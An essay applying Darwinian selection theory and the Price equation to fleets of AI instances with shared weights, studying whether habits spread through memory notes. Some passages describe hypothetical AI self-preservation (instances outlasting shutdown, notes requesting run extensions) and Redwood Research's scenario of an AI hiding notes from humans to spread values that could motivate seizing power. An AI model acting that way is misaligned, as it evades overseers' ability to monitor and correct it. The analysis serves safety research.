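# Natural selection among AI instances that share the same weights

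## AI fleets and the conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is the process in which a trait becomes more common in a population because the individuals that carry it survive longer or reproduce more than the others. Darwin proposed it for living things, but its logic doesn't depend on genes or bodies, and people have wondered whether it could apply to machines since at least 1863, when Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines". A company can now run thousands of copies of one large language model at once, all with the same trained weights but each working from different text. Some copies leave behind material that later copies read. A recent version of the question is whether some kinds of copy could crowd out others, as a fast-dividing strain of bacteria crowds out a slow one.

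People ask about this mostly because they worry about traits that nobody chose. Suppose some copies tend to keep a process running after their user has finished, or to leave more notes for the next copy. If later copies pick up the tendency, it could become common even though no developer wanted it and no copy was trying to spread it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that such a process requires no intention to reproduce. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems in the real world will eventually meet the conditions for natural selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy market deliberately built to meet them.

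### One set of weights, many instances

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running the model this way does not change the weights, so a provider can load the same weights onto many servers, and the copies stay identical however many conversations they handle.

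An instance is one running copy of the model, from its start to its end, along with its context, all the text it can currently read. People usually call an instance an agent when it can also operate other software over many steps. A fleet is a set of instances of one model, running at the same time or in succession. Fleets can be large. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026.

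Developers can also give some instances different weights by training them further, which is called fine-tuning. For example, the coding model DeepSWE-preview is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, a more general model. Apart from fine-tuned instances, every instance in a fleet has the same weights, so any difference in behaviour between two of them must come from something other than their weights.

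### Where the differences come from, and what is left of them

One source of variation is chance. The software that picks each token usually draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on testing AI-written code, describes how submitting the same prompt twice may produce programs that differ in a variable name or in the whole algorithm.

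*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times with an identical prompt and identical simulated tools. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical). The details they passed to those tools were less similar (0.69), and their final answers matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

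Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, doesn't eliminate chance in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, in a collection of 60,000 coding-agent runs, those with identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the tasks across ten repeats of the same test. According to the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, and this slightly changes the arithmetic.

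These random differences between instances end with the run. SGLang, a program for serving models, lets users fix the starting number of the random generator, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that number as a setting for each request, so a later instance gets its own draw. However, if an instance happens on an unusual approach and writes it down where later instances will read it, the approach can outlast the run. Chance then plays roughly the role that mutation plays in biology.

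The other differences come from what an instance has to read and what it can use, and they meet various fates:

- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions at the start of the context, belongs to whoever operates the fleet. The operator's software supplies it again to each new instance, so it outlasts all of them. It also tends to be the same across one operator's fleet.
- **The conversation** is more fragile. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Using the Messages API* that its interface is stateless, meaning that the customer's program must send the whole history again with every message. A newer option keeps the history on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. A customer can save a conversation and hand it to a new instance, and can even insert replies that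 no model wrote.
- **Memory** is stored text or data that outlasts one instance and that later ones can read. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, each session starts with a fresh context, but Anthropic has the software load up to 200 lines of an index of notes that earlier sessions wrote. Old transcripts disappear after a set period. The notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.
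- **Tools**, such as email or a code editor, come from the operator, as the system prompt does. Their effects can remain after the instance has gone: a changed file is still there for the next instance to open.

An inheritance channel is any route by which a trait of one instance makes a later instance resemble it, and a lineage is a chain of instances linked by such a channel. These channels can be limited in reach. In Claude Code, for example, all sessions on one code repository share a notes folder, but the notes are not copied to other machines. A helper instance started by a session does not normally receive the main session's notes. A fork, however, inherits the parent's conversation and system prompt.

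### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In his later versions, the conditions are variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents in those differences) and differential fitness (individuals with some variants survive longer or reproduce more). In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) stressed how little these conditions assume. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a cultural one would work as well as a genetic one.

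His own example shows that individuals need not compete for resources for selection to occur. Two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works through a similar case in which every cell splits into exactly two, type A after one day and type B after two. Starting from one cell of each, ten days give 1,024 cells of type A and 32 of type B. Type A grows from half the population to 97 percent of it only because its cells divide sooner, since no cell has more daughters than any other.

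Godfrey-Smith also explains that heredity requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from the two generations, though they need not be near-copies. Shared weights make instances of one model alike in many ways, but they don't provide heredity because they make an instance no more like its predecessor than like any other instance. The same is true of a system prompt that the whole fleet receives. John Endler's 1986 version of the conditions, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires a link between parents and offspring that is partly independent of their common environment, and a shared prompt is part of that environment.

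A hypothetical fleet can meet all the conditions for natural selection. A software firm runs one coding model on several hundred projects, each with its own memory folder. In some folders, an early instance has left a note to run the tests before handing over work. New instances read the folder and follow the note, so they behave more like their predecessors on that project than like instances on other projects. When engineers open a new project, they copy the folder from an old one that went well. If testing helps projects go well, the note will appear in a growing share of folders, even though the weights stay the same.

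Even without the folders and with the same prompt, instances differ by luck, and some do much better than others. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of its tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. The firm would gain nothing by picking out the lucky runs and starting the next batch from their settings, because the unlucky runs had the same settings. The variation is not heritable, so the expected score would be 34.4 percent again.

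There can be heredity without fitness differences. This would happen if the folders were restored but the notes differed only in something that didn't affect anyone's decisions, such as whether dates start with the day or the month. New instances would copy the style they found, so lineages would keep their style for as long as the folders lasted, but neither style would make a folder more likely to be copied. One style might still take over if engineers happened to copy its folders more often. Biologists call this drift, a change in how common a trait is that comes from chance and not from any advantage of the trait.

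A fleet can also lack the variation that natural selection requires. Anthropic lets an organisation install one instruction file for all Claude Code users on a machine, and individual developers cannot exclude it. If the firm put all its working habits in such a file and turned memory off, its instances would have no inherited differences for selection to act on, even if some got better results than others.

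Survival without reproduction is a borderline case of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he largely sides with those who regard such culling as only a part of natural selection. On this view, an AI instance that outlasted its intended shutdown would change the mix of instances running today, but the trait that kept it running could spread only if it were somehow passed to later instances.

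### Selection between models is a different question

Much of the writing on AI evolution concerns competition between models with different weights. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), the population consists of whole models, each with its own set of beliefs. Fitter models are more likely to become parents, and child models copy their parents' beliefs with occasional changes. Lo and Zhao write about instances, but they treat a lineage as a family that shares weights and infrastructure, and selection acts between these families. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), treats one cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation.

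Results of that kind don't transfer directly to a fleet. If customers abandon one company's model for another's, one set of weights becomes less widely used, but this doesn't show whether one habit is displacing another among instances of the model they switch to. The two processes can also have opposite effects. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle spreads inside cells and displaces the normal one, although moulds that carry only the abnormal particle die. A note-writing habit could likewise spread through a fleet and make the model worse to use, so that customers leave and the developer withdraws the model.

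### Meeting the conditions, and selection that matters

Even if we know that a fleet meets the three conditions for natural selection, we still know very little about how much effect selection will have.

The copying process may counteract selection. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. Height varies, is inherited and affects fitness, yet the average may not change. Biologists call this kind of built-in tendency mutation bias. Claude Code could have a similar bias, because the software reminds Claude to merge entries or drop stale ones when the index of notes nears its size limit. Those reminders would work against any habit that spread by making notes longer.

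Selection also takes time. Lewontin describes an evening primrose in which one type of pollen out-competes another by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, the weaker type becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. With an advantage of 1 percent, the same change takes about 231 generations. A trait with so small an advantage could be under selection without becoming much more common, because long before then a user may have cleared the memory folder, the operator may have rewritten the prompt, or the developer may have replaced the weights.

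## Conceptual analysis: what is copied, and what counts as offspring

Before we can measure whether one kind of thing is crowding out another, we have to decide what to count. In the software firm described earlier, engineers begin each new project by copying the memory folder of an old one. If they copy one folder ten times, the folder has ten offspring, and so does the note inside it about running the tests. The instance that wrote the note could have thousands, if we count every later instance that reads it. Counting folders can give a different result from counting instances, because a busy project may start five hundred instances in a month and a quiet one five, although each has a single folder.

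Biologists call the thing that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits the unit of selection. A fleet has four candidates: the running instance, the text it inherits, the persona (the character that the text leads the model to play) and the whole configuration of prompt, memory, tools and settings. More than one may qualify, just as selection can act on both bodies and the cells inside them.

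### Instances and texts

An instance rarely has a clear parent, even though it is the obvious candidate for offspring because it carries out the tasks. A fork in Claude Code does have one, since it inherits the conversation of the session that started it. An ordinary session starts because a user wants something done, whether or not earlier sessions left notes, so those sessions affect only what the new one is like. If forty of them have written to a folder, the next instance to open it has forty partial parents, some of which contributed a single line.

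The three conditions can still hold. Instances differ, they resemble the ones whose notes they read, and some have more readers than others. But an instance's "offspring" are then its readers, and the number of readers depends largely on how much work the project has. Treating each loading of the weights onto a server as a birth and each deletion as a death would make parents and offspring easy to identify, but the copies would be exact, so selection would have no variation to act on.

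Text is a better candidate, whether it is a note, a prompt or a skill file (written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task). When someone copies or edits a text, the original is the parent and the new version is its offspring. Texts vary, computers copy them almost perfectly, and people and instances copy some far more than others. System prompts don't vary within one operator's fleet, where every instance gets the same one, but they do vary among thousands of operators who borrow prompts from each other.

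Copies that nothing reads complicate this account. A nightly backup can produce hundreds of copies of a folder, but none affects any instance unless someone restores it. It seems sensible to count a copy as offspring only once an instance can read it.

### Reproduction with borrowed machinery

A note can be said to reproduce even though it can't copy itself, just as a virus reproduces even though its host cell builds the new viruses. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss this kind of case in a review that has the same title as the book it covers, Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Dennett asks Godfrey-Smith to imagine a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A program shuffles the two sequences as sperm and egg formation would, and combines them. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg cell, which grows into a boy called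 Hal.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that Hal is the couple's offspring. He compares the case to retroviruses, whose RNA becomes DNA and then RNA again in the new viruses. When the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a hand-crafted genome, Godfrey-Smith remarked that such a creature has both a formal parent, the source of its structure, and a material parent, the source of its matter. Dennett thinks inheritance is fundamentally a transfer of information, while Godfrey-Smith thinks it is only the re-creation of a structure, but a copied note counts as offspring on both views.

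In these terms, an older note is the formal parent of a newer one, which the operator's servers physically produce. The comparison with viruses is weaker in one respect, because a host cell doesn't judge a virus before making more of it, whereas an instance may shorten a note, correct it or leave it out.

### The persona as a symptom

A language model can continue a text in the voice of many characters, and everything in its context narrows down which one it plays. Some users have reported personas that encourage them to share prompts which bring the same character back in another conversation. The persona exists only while a model is playing it, so the thing that spreads between conversations is a pattern of information. That pattern can be stored in a prompt, on a web page or in the memory of a user who knows what to type.

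On this view the pattern is the parasite, the model and the user are both its hosts, and the persona is a symptom of infection. The best biological comparison may be a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

If this is right, a persona's apparent intentions are poor evidence about how the pattern behaves. A persona could be consistently kind and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting its users. If people save and share conversations with personas that express distress, such personas will become more common, whether or not anything is suffering.

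The comparison with parasites also leads to predictions. A biological parasite that takes too much from its host may kill it before spreading, and the level of harm that best helps it spread depends on how it gets from one host to the next. A pattern that relies on one user's long attachment should therefore do fairly little harm, while one that spreads through mass posting can do more and still spread. Under strong selection, distinct strains should appear for different routes. Features that help a pattern survive copying should last, and decorative ones, such as a favourite symbol, should come and go. If the personas stayed much the same everywhere, that would be evidence against strong selection.

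The theory is testable, but it is hard to say where one pattern ends and another begins. Two prompts with no sentence in common may evoke the same persona, and changing one line of either may evoke a different one. If we define the pattern by its wording, the two prompts are unrelated, but if we define it by its effect, the explanation becomes circular, because the pattern was supposed to explain the persona.

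Instances can also resemble each other without any line of descent. A model asked in many separate conversations to choose a name for itself may often pick the same one, because its weights make that name likely. Evidence that a persona is heritable would therefore have to show that it appears more often in conversations that include the text than in other conversations with the same model.

### Whole configurations and whole models

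When engineers copy a folder together with its prompt, tools and settings, they copy a configuration, and its parent is the configuration they started from. The three conditions can hold here too. A configuration has an advantage over a single note as a candidate because engineers judge the work that the whole configuration produces, so a note succeeds or fails along with the rest of it.

The parts of a configuration don't stay together. An engineer can take the prompt from one project, the memory from a second and a skill file from a website, which gives the new configuration three parents. The more freely people mix the parts, the less a configuration behaves like one individual, and the more sense it makes to track the parts separately.

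Three measures from Godfrey-Smith help decide what counts as offspring. They are whether a new individual starts from a narrow bottleneck (such as a single cell), whether some parts specialise in reproduction, and how integrated the whole is. Humans score high on all three, and oaks are more like us on these measures than aspen groves or buffalo herds are. Among AI instances, a new session that starts from a short index of notes passes through a bottleneck, but a configuration copied whole does not.

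Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, places the Darwinian population one level higher, treating a whole trained model with frozen weights as the organism and training as its development. A model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, distil it (train another model to imitate it) or use it as the basis for the next generation. The population is Darwinian if descendants inherit substantial structure, such as weights or a training recipe; lineages differ through inherited changes; and developers are more likely to keep, copy or build on models that perform well when deployed.

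By this definition, ten thousand instances of one model are the same organism, so the spread of a habit among them is not selection at Dalla Riva's level. The definition doesn't rule out selection at a lower level. He calls his result a conditional framework and thinks its assumptions are more plausible for populations of very small laboratory models than for the commercial market.

One of Dalla Riva's theorems does apply to instances. He proves that the weights alone determine which situations a frozen model can tell apart under at least one prompt. Changing the prompt can change which of those distinctions the model makes, but it can't add new ones. Selection among notes therefore has to work within limits set by training, although those limits may be wide.

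If the model is the organism, its instances are like the cells of a body, which also share a genome. Godfrey-Smith describes the evolution of multicellular bodies as "de-Darwinizing" their cells. The cells still vary and divide, but they compete much less than their single-celled ancestors did, except when they become cancerous. An operator does something similar to a fleet of instances by giving them all the same notes and letting none of them write new ones.

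### Why three conditions are not enough

Godfrey-Smith doesn't think that choosing a unit and then checking for variation, heredity and fitness differences is enough to settle whether a process counts as natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* argues that people use such lists both to define natural selection and to give conditions that will make a population change. A list simple enough to predict change misses some real cases, and broadening it to cover every case leaves it predicting very little.

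One of his counterexamples fits the firm's folders well. Suppose there are six projects, and three of the folders contain the note about testing. Engineers set up new projects from all six and then close the old ones:

| Old folder | New projects started from it | New projects that have the note |
|---|---|---|
| Three folders without the note | 1 each | 0 |
| Two folders with the note | 1 each | 2 |
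| One folder with the note, from a very successful project | 7 | 4 |

Folders with the note had an average of three successors each, against one for the others, and most of those successors also had the note. Yet six of the twelve new folders have the note, the same proportion as before. The folder that engineers copied most was also the one whose copies lost the note most often. Godfrey-Smith discusses an analysis by Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, that explains how this can happen. A trait can correlate with reproductive success, and parents' traits can correlate with their offspring's, even if the successful parents' offspring don't carry the trait.

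Selection can also occur without changing a trait's average. If very short notes omit too much and very long ones get cut off, engineers may mostly copy notes of medium length. If the instances that update those notes make some longer and some shorter, the next set of folders may have the same mix of lengths as the last.

A trait can also spread without helping. Suppose the folder with the testing note also contains dates written with the day first. If engineers copy the folder because its projects go well, the date style spreads too, though it contributed nothing. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Godfrey-Smith deals with both hitchhiking and drift by adding a causal requirement. In his final version, evolution by natural selection is change due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction. To test whether the date style meets this requirement, we could change it in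 some folders, leave everything else alone, and see whether engineers copy those folders more or less often.

### How Darwinian is a fleet?

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith replaces the yes-or-no question with one of degree. In the minimal sense, a Darwinian population is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and it needs the three ingredients only to some extent. Paradigm cases, which any biologist would recognise at once, also score high on several further parameters. The table lists five of these, following Dennett and a separate review with the same title as the book.

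| Parameter | What it measures | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| H | How faithfully offspring inherit traits | Useful traits fade faster than they accumulate |
| V | How much variation there is | Selection has little to choose from |
| α | How far one member's reproduction comes at another's expense | Types can grow side by side |
| C | Whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | The population gets stuck with poor arrangements |
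| S | How far success depends on a member's own features | Change is mostly drift |

In a fleet with copied folders, fidelity (H) is very high when software copies the files, but it drops when an instance condenses twenty notes into one summary. Godfrey-Smith similarly thinks that human cultural change loses its Darwinian character if people combine many sources and rework them intelligently. Behaviour is also copied less exactly than text. In Yagubyan's tests, agents with identical prompts mostly used the same tools in the same order but rarely gave identical answers.

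Variation (V) depends on the operator. A firm will have a lot of variation if it lets every project keep its own notes, and almost none if it relies on a central instruction file.

Competition (α) is easy to find among texts. Once Claude Code's index of notes reaches its 200-line limit, a new line can get in only by displacing an old one. Folders compete whenever an engineer chooses one as the template for a new project. Instances compete less directly, since a provider can often start another without stopping the first. *The Units of Selection* counted growth without competition as selection, but *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) agrees with Godfrey-Smith that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the paradigm cases. The article adds a requirement based on the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability, roughly, whether members of a population could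 take one another's place. Instances of one model largely meet this requirement, because any of them could have received another's context.

Continuity (C) is probably mediocre. Many changes of wording make no difference, but deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. This would be a serious obstacle for an organism that relies on random mutation. An engineer or an instance can avoid it by rewriting the whole note, but then much of the improvement comes from whoever rewrote it.

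I'd expect a fleet to do worst on S, the dependence of success on a member's own features. The engineers copy folders from projects that went well, but a project may have gone well because the task was easy or the client was patient. The review gives a similar example from culture, a song that spreads partly because its record company has good access to advertising. Location also matters inside bodies, where only cells in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, can have descendants in the next generation, however healthy the other cells are. Like a skin cell, an instance that can't write to any memory can't leave descendants, whatever its own features.

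So a fleet with notes can be a Darwinian population in the minimal sense while being some way from a paradigm case. The operator can bring it closer, for example by comparing folders only on projects of similar difficulty, so that success depends more on the notes themselves.

### Persistence without offspring

A trait that keeps an instance running will become more common among running instances as others stop running, even if nothing inherits it. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as only part of natural selection.

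Still, there is a reasonable case for counting differential survival alone as selection. The textbook criterion for evolution is a change in gene frequencies, and deaths can change them without any reproduction. Godfrey-Smith first replies that the change should be measured across generations, but he recognizes that most populations have no common generation, so it's unclear whose reproduction we should wait for. The same is true of a fleet of AI instances, which start and stop at all hours. He concludes that it is an empty question how small a fragment of the selection process still deserves the name. His own summary leaves out differences in survival that never lead to differences in reproduction. Dennett gives survival more weight. He wants to treat the gradient from differential persistence to differential replication as a separate dimension, partly because it could help explain how life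 began.

Differences in survival alone can make a trait more common. In an invented example, an operator starts 1,000 instances, and half of them happen to have a habit that makes users slower to close them. Each hour, users close 0.5 percent of the instances with the habit and 1 percent of the others. After 100 hours, about 303 instances with the habit and 183 without it remain, so the share with the habit has risen from 50 to 62 percent. After 500 hours the share is over 92 percent, but only about 44 instances are left.

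Now suppose the operator replaces every closed instance with a fresh one, which has an even chance of picking up the habit. Instances with the habit last twice as long on average, so they settle at two-thirds of the fleet. If new instances instead inherited the habit from instances already running, the share with the habit would keep rising towards 100 percent. Differences in survival can therefore change the makeup of a fleet, but without inheritance the change is limited.

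It is harder to say what counts as offspring when an instance runs for a very long time. When its context fills up, software may condense the text into a summary from which the instance continues. The later stage depends on the summary much as a new session depends on old notes, so we could count it as offspring. The instance would then be a lineage with one member at a time. Such a lineage can accumulate changes, and the longer it lasts, the more chances it has to acquire others that help it last. But it can't multiply, and when someone closes the instance, the changes are lost unless it has written them to memory.

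### Is directed transmission selection?

So far, the notes have spread because other people or programs copied them. In directed transmission, an instance deliberately writes something for later instances to take up. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about a dangerous form of this, in which the values that spread are "misaligned", meaning they conflict with what the developer intended.

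The essay imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but now and then it leaves a prominent note in a memory that humans can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Over many such notes, the objection could grow into a lasting value strong enough to motivate taking power from the developer. The essay argues more generally that values which favour long-term influence are especially likely to be passed on, because they give an instance a reason to make later instances share them, whereas a preference for tidy code does not. Redwood Research calls the risk "currently speculative" and knows of no clear concrete example.

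Whether this is natural selection depends on how we count offspring. The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is the value of the trait in each parent, and w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(w, Z), measures the extent to which parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a narrow use of "natural selection" that refers only to the covariance term.

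Suppose two folders out of ten contain an influence-seeking note. A folder scores 1 if it has the note and 0 if not, so the average is 0.2. In one scenario, engineers abandon four of the folders without the note and replace them with copies of the two that have it. Six of the ten folders now have the note, so the average is 0.6. Each original carrier has left three folders, counting itself. The whole increase of 0.4 is in the covariance term, which means it is due to selection.

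In another scenario, engineers abandon no folders. Instances working from the two carrier folders write the note into four others, and the average again rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If each folder is the parent of its own later version, every folder has exactly one offspring, so the covariance is zero. The whole increase then falls in the last term, along with mutation bias. If we count texts instead of folders, the note in each newly converted folder descends from a note in a carrier folder. The carriers then have three offspring each, the four overwritten texts have none, and the increase of 0.4 is back in the covariance term.

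I think the second count is better for directed transmission. It follows the channel through which the trait was inherited, and it meets Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement because the note's content causes it to spread. Godfrey-Smith doesn't require variation to be random, so the count still applies when an instance writes the note on purpose. He adds, though, that selection may explain less when variation isn't random. If an instance writes a persuasive note on its first attempt, the note is persuasive because of the instance's reasoning, though selection may still explain how it became common.

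This makes the Redwood argument coherent as an argument about selection, but doesn't show that the selection would be strong. Sceptics can reply that training already selects among behaviours far more intensely than deployment does, since reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scores well. If that process hasn't produced a power-seeking model, a weaker process acting on text probably won't either, because the same facts about the model affect what both processes produce. The weights also limit what a note can do, and there may be no text that would reliably turn current models into schemers. On this view, the habits most likely to spread through notes are the bad ones we already see in training, such as careless work or gaming a test.

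There are two main answers to this. First, almost nothing an instance does in training matters after the exercise ends, apart from its effect on the weights. In deployment the project continues and later instances can help or harm it, so an instance would more naturally think about the distant future. Second, an instance with long-term aims would look for ways to spread its values, while one that cares only about its current score has no particular reason to. The sceptical reply is also weaker if a developer works hard to prevent scheming in training but ignores it in deployment, or if future memories aren't made of text.

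I find the sceptics more convincing for text memories, mainly because of timing. When a note makes an instance look good on today's task, the effect can show within hours and engineers may copy the note the same day, whereas a note that helps only at the end of a six-month project goes through two rounds of selection a year.

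## Mathematical models: how strong selection among instances would have to be

Whether two rounds of selection a year are enough to spread a note depends on how much the note gains in each round. In a hypothetical example, a company keeps 1,000 memory files, one for each project, and 100 of them contain a note that makes an instance ask the operator to extend its run. Longer runs get more done, so engineers tend to like the results, and they copy files with the note 1.1 times as often as the others. In each cycle, they replace all 1,000 files with copies of old ones.

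### What one cycle does

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the equation that helped to classify directed transmission with the average fitness, w̄, kept separate:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The symbols have these meanings in the fleet:

- **z** is the trait of one old file, 1 if it has the note and 0 if not. Its average, **z̄**, is the share of files with the note, and **Δz̄** is the change in that share over one cycle.
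- **w** is the file's fitness, the number of copies it leaves relative to the other files. It is 1.1 for files with the note and 1 for the rest, so the average, **w̄**, is 1.01.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance, the average of w times z minus the product of their averages.
- **Δz** is the difference between a file's copies, on average, and the file itself. **E(w Δz)** is the average of w times Δz over all the old files.

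The covariance is again the part due to selection. The other term, for change during transmission, is zero if every copy is perfect. The covariance is 0.11 − (1.01 × 0.1) = 0.009, and dividing by 1.01 gives 0.0089. The share of files with the note therefore rises from 10 percent to about 10.9 percent.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the covariance equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Here the slope is 0.1 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The same advantage therefore has a larger effect when the fleet is more evenly mixed. If half the files had the note, its share would rise by 2.4 percentage points in a cycle, compared with 0.01 points if one file in 1,000 had it.

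Critics of the equation have compared it to a footballer's advice to score more goals than the other team, which is true but doesn't help in planning a match. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a definition of selection, just as the advice is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. Frank points out that the equation can also be used to analyse changes that have already happened. An operator who knows which files had the note before and after a cycle, and which old file each new one came from, can calculate both terms from those records.

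The covariance also includes hitchhiking. Suppose the extension note has no effect on copying, but a note about running tests gives a file a 20 percent advantage. Half of all files have the testing note, including 90 of the 100 with the extension note. Engineers would then copy files with the extension note about 1.08 times as often as the others, and the extension note's share would rise to 10.7 percent. To separate the two effects, Frank describes fitting a regression that predicts each file's fitness from both traits at once. With enough files, the advantage would appear in the testing note's coefficient.

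### Why identical instances don't respond

Animal breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation:

R = S h²

The selection differential, S, is the average trait of the parents, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average trait in the next generation. Heritability, written h² but not the square of another quantity here, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation by splitting each individual's trait, z, into a part that it transmits, g, and a part that it doesn't, ε. Heritability is then Var(g)/Var(z), the variance of the transmitted part divided by the total variance.

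Under the formula, a firm gains nothing by copying the settings of its lucky runs. Suppose 1,000 instances have no memory files and share the same weights and prompt. Each has a 10 percent chance of asking for an extension, and which ones ask depends on the random choice of tokens. To start the next batch, the operator copies the settings of each instance that asked 1.1 times as often as the settings of each instance that didn't. The selection differential is 0.0089, as it was with the memory files. But every instance has the same transmissible part, a 10 percent tendency to ask, so Var(g) and heritability are both zero. The operator can again expect 10 percent of the next batch to ask.

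The response would still be zero if selection were stronger. For example, if the operator copied only the settings of instances that asked, S would be about a hundred times larger, at 0.9, with the same result.

Most real notes would fall between these extremes because they don't fully determine behaviour. Suppose instances that read the note ask for an extension 80 percent of the time, and the others ask 5 percent of the time. With the note in 10 percent of files, 12.5 percent of instances ask. Suppose also that asking leads engineers to copy a file 10 percent more often. Heritability is then about 0.46. The share of instances that ask should rise to 13.0 percent in the next cycle, compared with 13.6 percent if heritability were 1. Engineers would copy files with the note only about 1.07 times as often as the rest, because some of the instances that read it don't ask.

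### How many cycles it takes

With perfect copying, each cycle multiplies the ratio of files with the note to files without it by 1.1. If 100 of 1,000 files have the note at the start, the ratio is 1 to 9 and takes about 23 cycles to reach 1 to 1. If only one file has it, this takes about 73 cycles.

The note can spread from one file to half the fleet in two and a half months if engineers copy files every day, but it takes 36 years if they copy files twice a year. At the slower rate, even going from 10 percent to half takes more than 11 years. The projects and tools would have changed long before then, and probably the model too.

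These figures assume that the advantage stays constant. Frank explains that the Price equation describes a single step and doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. A model that does so needs further assumptions such as this one, which could easily be wrong here. Engineers might welcome a few requests for more time but find them annoying when they come up in a third of all projects. If the advantage disappeared once 30 percent of files had the note, the note would stop spreading.

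### Copies that lose the note

So far every copy of a file has kept the note. In practice an instance may shorten a file when it starts a new project, or an engineer may delete lines that seem irrelevant. If s is the note's copying advantage and u is the share of copies that lose it, a rare note spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

With an advantage of 10 percent and a loss rate of 5 percent, the product is 1.045, so a rare note still grows by 4.5 percent per cycle. With a loss rate of 10 percent, the product is 0.99 and the note slowly disappears. At this advantage, a rare note spreads only if the loss rate is below about 9 percent.

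Losses also limit how common the note can become. As the note spreads, files with it increasingly compete with each other, so their advantage over the average file shrinks, while the same fraction of copies still loses the note. With a 5 percent loss rate, the two effects balance when 45 percent of files have the note. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay.

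New files that don't come from any old file have the same effect. The original Price equation can't account for them because it assumes that everything in the second population descends from something in the first. Frank discusses an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for descendants without ancestors, such as an immigrant or a newly invented idea. If engineers start 10 percent of projects with an empty file, the note fails even if every copy is perfect. Periodic resets would add to the losses.

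### Notes that the copying process adds

Losses make the transmission term of the Price equation negative. The term can also be positive, because an instance may write the note into a file that didn't have it. Both effects are forms of mutation bias.

Suppose that in each cycle 1 percent of the copies of files without the note gain it because the model sometimes writes such things. When 10 percent of files have the note, this adds 0.89 percentage points to the note's share, exactly as much as the 10 percent copying advantage does. In general, new writing adds more than selection does whenever its rate is higher than s times the note's current share. If only one file in 1,000 has the note, a writing rate above one in 10,000 is enough to outweigh selection.

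The early spread of a note is poor evidence of selection. Since all the instances have the same weights, they probably tend to add and remove similar things, which would push every lineage in the same direction at once. With a writing rate of 1 percent, a loss rate of 5 percent and no copying advantage, the note would settle in about 17 percent of files.

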